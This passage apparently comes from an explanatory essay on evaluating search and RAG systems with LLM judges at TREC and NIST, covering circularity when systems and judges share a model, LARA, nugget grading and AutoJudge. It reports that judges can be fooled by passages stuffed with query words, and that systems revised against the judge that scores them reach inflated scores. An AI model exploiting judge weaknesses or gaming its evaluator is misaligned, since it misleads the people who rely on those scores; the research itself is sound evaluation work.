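One team, WaterlooClarke, built such a system on purpose. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, describe a run in which the team pooled the results of 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them. The run came fifth under UMBRELA's key and 28th under the assessors' key. A second run from the team used a language model to reorder the track's baseline results, which raised the baseline from ninth to fourth place under the assessors' key, so developers also have a legitimate reason to build judges into their systems.

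Clarke and Dietz also found that the high overall agreement came partly from weak systems, which any key can tell apart from good ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau fell to 0.51, which means the two keys ordered roughly one pair in four differently. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because good systems have similar scores and the human key covered only 27 topics. Two human keys might also disagree about systems this close. Still, researchers who propose a new method usually need to show that it beats the best existing ones, and the automatic key was unreliable for comparing systems at that level.

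They then simulated what would happen if every team adopted UMBRELA, by reordering all the runs according to its grades. The reordered runs generally scored better under the human judgments. But when UMBRELA's grades also served as the answer key, tau fell from about 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five. The last figure covers only ten pairs of systems, so it deserves little weight. The scores are better evidence, because twelve systems had a nearly perfect nDCG of above 0.95 under UMBRELA's key but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the assessors' key. The simulation is an extreme case because every system used exactly the grades that later scored it, though any team could have come close to this by running the public tool.

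Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, suggest reserving one model or model family for judging and not using it in the systems under test. They acknowledge this may not be enough, because different models learn from overlapping text and can share biases.

A language model judge can also share errors with a system that contains no language model. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, asked nine models to label 4,222 passages that NIST's assessors had already judged. The best models agreed with the assessors about as well as people had agreed with one another in earlier studies. When one of the stronger models labelled a passage not relevant, the assessor agreed at least 82% of the time, but when it labelled a passage relevant, the assessor agreed only 39% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and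 the prompt. The passages the models wrongly accepted tended to contain many of the query's words.

To test whether the words themselves were responsible, Alaofi's team generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant". GPT-4o mostly avoided this mistake, but the models made more errors on real off-topic passages with the query inserted. Word-matching search engines make a similar mistake when they return irrelevant documents that contain the right words. A judge with this weakness would therefore accept the typical mistakes of word-matching systems and score those systems too highly.

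All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may be harder to fool. But developers will build search systems from the newer models too, so judges and systems could still share whatever errors remain.

### Asking people about the uncertain cases

Soboroff has also worked on a compromise in which people make some of the judgments and a language model makes the rest. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a method called LARA for deciding how to divide the judgments between them.

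The language model first estimates the probability of each relevance grade for every document. If it gives one document a 52% chance of being relevant and another a 95% chance, a person's time is better spent on the first. But the model's probabilities can be wrong. If only half of the documents it rates at 80% turn out to be relevant, those documents are more uncertain than its probabilities indicate. LARA therefore uses each human judgment to correct the probabilities, picks the document that now looks most uncertain, sends it to an assessor, and repeats until the budget runs out. The corrected model then labels the remaining documents.

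Takehi and colleagues compared LARA with other methods on four older TREC collections, including TREC-8 and TREC-COVID. They measured how well each method reproduced the ranking of systems under the full set of human judgments. At almost every budget, LARA beat the alternatives, including methods that used only human judgments and methods that relied on the model's uncorrected probabilities.

LARA fits Soboroff's exception for judges with extra information, because its corrections come from human judgments on the test topics. It also avoids a problem with post-editing, because the person's label replaces the model's. Soboroff warns that people trust computers too much, and Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer first tended to accept it, even when it was wrong.

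LARA is weakest where the model labels documents incorrectly with high confidence. It sends few of these documents to a person, so it is unlikely to discover the errors, and a search system built on the same model may return exactly those documents. For a similar weakness in the 2007 classifier, Soboroff suggests having people judge some of the machine's labels to estimate how often it is wrong. For LARA, that would mean using part of the human judging budget on documents the model labels with high confidence.

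## From scoring generated answers to calling a system trustworthy

Relevance judgments work as an answer key for systems that return documents, but a RAG system writes an answer in its own words, so assessors can't grade it by looking up document numbers in a list. TREC grades these answers with a method that grew out of older tests of question answering and summarisation. An assessor lists the facts or questions that a good answer on a topic should cover, called nuggets, and then counts how many each answer covers.

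### How assessors grade an answer

Soboroff and Awad describe how assessors work in RAGTIME, the 2025 track on multilingual reports. Assessors first read the pooled documents and grade each one on a four-level scale. The top grade, "very valuable", is for documents that a report on the topic would cite early, perhaps on the first page. For each document in the top two grades, the assessor writes down a sentence to use later. Next, the assessor decides whether each document cited in the generated reports supports the sentence that cites it. The assessor then turns the saved sentences into nuggets, which in RAGTIME are short factual questions, and matches the sentences of each report to them.

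The citations help catch hallucinations, the false or misleading statements that language models sometimes produce. A made-up sentence will normally cite a document that is irrelevant or does not support it, so the assessor can mark it wrong. Only sentences that cite a relevant, supporting document can earn credit for a nugget.

Soboroff also co-wrote *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024), which proposes a similar framework called ARGUE. Its nuggets are questions with answers, and any extra facts in a report must also have support in the document collection. According to *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a grader makes a series of eight yes/no judgments, which produce scores for nugget recall (the share of nuggets that the report covers) and sentence precision (how well the report cites its factual statements). In line with Soboroff's argument about answer keys, he and his co-authors want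 people to prepare the test data, so that the ranking reflects how effective the systems are rather than how closely they match a machine's output.

Suppose a user asks about an invented rail strike in Northport. The assessor writes three "vital" nuggets, for the strike's length, cause and outcome, and one "okay" nugget, which is useful but not essential, about freight trains. A system writes four sentences:

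| Sentence | Cited document | Support | Nugget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drivers in Northport struck for nine days over night-shift pay. | 12, which reports both facts | Full | Length, cause |
| 2. The strike stopped all commuter trains and hurt local shops. | 47, which mentions only the trains | Partial | None |
| 3. It ended when the union accepted a 4% raise. | 19, written before the settlement | None | Outcome |
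| 4. Freight trains kept running. | No citation | None | Freight |

TREC's RAG track gives a sentence 1 point for full support from its citation, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. If an answer has four sentences, and three of them have one citation each, giving full, partial and no support, its weighted precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5 and its weighted recall is 1.5/4, or about 0.38.

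The nugget score depends on which rule the grader follows. Under the rule Soboroff and Awad describe, sentence 3 earns no credit because its citation fails, so the answer covers two of the three vital nuggets. The RAG track grades nuggets and citations separately. Its main nugget score is the share of vital nuggets that the text fully expresses, so the same answer scores 3/3 despite the failed citation.

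### What the 2025 results show

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report the opposite case in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. A run named "no-llm-refined" had the best citation score of all, 0.84, but the lowest vital-nugget score of the 20 runs that assessors graded fully by hand, 0.06. A reader could check most of its text but would learn very little of what they had asked about. The run with the best nugget score, 0.39, had a citation score of 0.36.

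These figures come from small samples. The track had 105 topics, which its organisers generated automatically from clusters of related search queries. Assessors graded nuggets for 22 topics and citations for 17. They checked only the first document that each sentence cited.

The two official accounts also differ on who wrote the nuggets. According to Soboroff and Awad, assessors wrote short sentences as they read, then refined them into nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues write that several language models drafted the nuggets and assessors then edited them. If the models wrote the first draft, the key may lack facts that the models missed and the assessors did not think to add.

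Upadhyay and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, instead of people, match answers to the same edited nuggets. All 20 runs scored higher than with human matching. The run that had been best rose from 0.39 to 0.48, but another rose from 0.37 to 0.50 and overtook it. The rankings still agreed well overall.

Language models are lenient about citations too. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which Soboroff co-wrote, compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's assessors on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on which of three support labels to give 56% of the time. The assessors labelled 35% of the pairs as having no support, while GPT-4o gave that label to 18%. On another set of topics, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement was 72%. The topics differed, but the higher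 agreement is what one would expect if people tend to accept a label they have already seen.

Despite these disagreements, the rankings of runs had a Kendall's tau of 0.88 for weighted precision and 0.89 for weighted recall when assessors worked from scratch. As with Voorhees's assessors, the many disagreements on single items had little effect on how the systems ranked.

The assessors were sometimes wrong. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disputed pairs to another person, who agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others seemed to have relied on their own knowledge. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating security specialists as police or ignoring the end of a sentence.

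That is evidence against treating every human label as correct, though it comes from one extra person and only from disputed cases. The team also had a second model, Llama 3.1, label the same pairs. On the pairs from the first set of topics, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the extra person did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 against 0.29. (Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) Both models chose "partial support" for about half of all the disputed pairs. Models from different companies can evidently have similar labeling tendencies, so a second model is a weaker check on the first than it might seem.

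Relevance was harder for the models. In a 2025 task that asked for grades from 0 to 4, the best entry matched the assessors on 34% of its labels, with a kappa of 0.21. Another entry matched them on 32%, but its kappa was 0, meaning it agreed with them no more often than expected by chance.

Adding machine labels can make an estimate only slightly more precise. *The RAT* (2026) started with 200 human labels for a RAG system and added 5,000 from a language model. The width of the confidence interval for the success rate fell only from 0.094 to 0.080, because the model accepted too many bad results. If the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, about 76 more human labels would have narrowed the interval as much.

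### What the grading misses

Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that assessors do not check whether a sentence is true, or whether some document other than the cited one supports it. If document 12 is wrong and the Northport strike lasted eight days, sentence 1 still counts as fully supported. Sentence 3 counts as unsupported even if it is true. A citation score therefore measures faithfulness to the cited documents, and a system that accurately repeats a bad source can score well.

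The grading also does not measure presentation. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that randomly shuffling an answer's sentences would not change its score. The Northport answer, for example, would score the same with its sentences in reverse order, beginning with the freight trains and ending with the strike.

The third limit affects later research most. In a search test, a new system that returns document 12 gets credit from the existing judgment of that document. But a new RAG system might write that the Northport walkout "went on for over a week", a sentence no assessor has judged. Someone has to grade it before the system can be scored, so judgments of generated sentences can't be reused the way relevance judgments can. Soboroff and Awad call this a barrier to research that depends on data.

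One remedy is to keep human-written grading rubrics and have a language model use them to score new answers. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) does this for DRAGUN, a TREC track in which systems help readers judge whether a news article is trustworthy. This partly meets Soboroff's objection, because people decide what a good answer should contain. But the model still determines whether each answer contains it, and GPT-4.1 gave too much credit at that step in the RAG track.

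### AutoJudge

In 2026 TREC started AutoJudge, a track that tests LLM judges. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues point out in their proposal, *TREC Auto-Judge*, that each TREC track has been choosing its own judge, with little evidence that the choice was a good one. AutoJudge gives every entrant the same anonymous runs from other tracks. Each entrant's judge scores and ranks the runs, and the organisers compare its ranking with the one from human assessments. The judges finish before those assessments come out, so they cannot have memorised them.

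Dietz and colleagues plan to name the best judge and encourage researchers to use it when they cannot get human assessments. They also want to measure known weaknesses, such as a judge's preference for text from its own model and its vulnerability to text written to fool it. In later years they hope to add deliberate attacks and to test judges that work alongside assessors.

The deadline for the first full round was 14 October 2026, and TREC Auto-Judge, the track's website, schedules the comparison with human assessments for after the TREC 2026 conference. A pilot on the 2025 runs gives an early indication of how simple judges perform. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, tried two language models and a formula that uses only word matching and answer length. The table gives the Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the official one, with nugget coverage as the official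 measure for RAGTIME:

| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula without a language model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

On DRAGUN the formula beat both models on this measure, although the models did better on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The good results on RAGTIME are less impressive than they look because they measure agreement with another Llama model, which produced the official scores for that track.

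These were simple prompts on models that were already old in 2026, so the full track may well find better judges. But the track's design has the limit Soboroff's theorem describes. A judge that found supporting text the assessors had missed would lose points for it. This is an inference from his argument about search systems. The disputed labels in the 2024 study suggest it could matter in practice.

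### From a score to trustworthiness

Upadhyay and colleagues write that the RAG track aims to encourage "trustworthy, context-aware systems". NIST has its own account of what trustworthy means. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
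- fair, with harmful bias managed

Nugget and citation scores bear mainly on the first. They provide evidence that a system covers what people wanted to know and stays faithful to its sources, at least on the topics tested. Citations also help with transparency because a reader can look up where a claim came from, although they do not explain why the system chose that source or left out another. The scores provide no evidence about the rest. The system that wrote the Northport answer could reveal users' private data or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page and still get the same scores.

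The underlying issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the example of a maths benchmark, which measures how accurately a model answers a set of problems but is often described as measuring mathematical reasoning. Calling a system trustworthy is a much bigger claim than saying it cites supporting documents, so it needs more evidence. The post also lists as open questions how far test results apply to real use and when evaluators can rely on LLM judges.

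If a score measures agreement with an answer key, as Soboroff argues, then a certificate based on that score is evidence only of that agreement. This is also an inference, since his argument is about relevance judgments, not about certifying AI systems.

### Checking claims as the system writes

Another NIST project uses language models in a way that seems to conflict with Soboroff's advice. The 2026 NIST presentation *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes automatic checks that run while a system writes a research report. For each citation, an LLM judge compares the claim with the source. One probe checks whether the source supports or contradicts the claim. A second checks that the report keeps the source's caveats, so that "suggests" does not become "proves". A third flags claims that go further than the evidence, such as a broad conclusion from a narrow finding.

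In the demonstration, a language model wrote about computing from a single textbook. The judge's feedback can go back to the system, which could correct its mistakes before anyone reads the report. NIST presents the probes as part of the groundwork for "justified trust" in AI. It lists automatic correction as future work, along with testing whether that makes reports more accurate.

Each probe involves a judgment about one claim and one known source. Unlike an answer key, the probes are not used to rank competing systems or decide what a complete report should contain. Even an imperfect check may be better than none. Soboroff's objection becomes relevant when someone uses the probes' own results as evidence that the system is trustworthy.

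Some rough arithmetic shows why. In the 2024 study, when NIST's assessors found no support for a sentence, GPT-4o rated it fully supported 17% of the time. Suppose a probe has that error rate, and a report makes 100 claims, of which 20 lack support. The probe passes about three of the 20. If the system rewrites the other 17 until they pass, the report is probably much better. But it now has a perfect score from the probe with at least three unsupported claims still in it, and each rewrite gives the probe another chance to pass an unsupported claim.

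A newer judge may make fewer mistakes, and some of GPT-4o's apparent errors were the assessors' mistakes. But readers still couldn't tell from the final score how many bad claims remain, because the system has revised its report to score well with the same judge. Soboroff's suggestion for the 2007 classifier would also work here. People could check a random sample of the claims, including ones the probe passed, and publish the error rate.

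### Testing with users

Even a report with perfect citations can mislead someone who misreads it or relies on it too much. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) therefore includes people in its tests. NIST (2025) reported on a pilot with three kinds of application, which planned meals, planned trips, or discussed television series without giving away the plot. Testers sent each application a fixed set of prompts, tried to make it break its rules, and used it as an ordinary person might. Annotators then labelled the conversations. The testers acting as ordinary users also answered a questionnaire about whether they trusted the application and, for example, how likely they were to cook the meal it had recommended.

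NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The scores depended heavily on the kind of test. One meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, which included a nut allergy and a request for nearly raw hamburgers, but only 2.80 in tests with ordinary users. Within those user tests, it scored 3.56 based on the annotators' labels and 2.03 based on the users' answers. This gap is hard to interpret because the annotators and users answered different questions, but people may be satisfied with an application whose failures they did not notice.

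ARIA measures more of what matters for trust than a citation score does, but the pilot was small. Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, and NIST is still working on how to express the uncertainty in the scores. In the first round of labelling, annotators considered whether the application had broken a rule in 741 cases and could not decide in 111 of them.

Tests before release cannot cover everything that happens afterwards. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that even together, benchmarks, leaderboards and audits cannot assure people that a system will work in different fields or for different groups of users. They point to medicine, where regulators require trials before a drug's release and collect reports of harm after it. Such reports about a COVID-19 vaccine helped reveal cases of heart inflammation and led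 to a warning and a change in dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want similar monitoring for generative AI, and they want developers to use the results when designing the tests they run before release. For instance, if users often misunderstood code that a model had written, later tests could check whether the code was easy to read as well as whether it worked.
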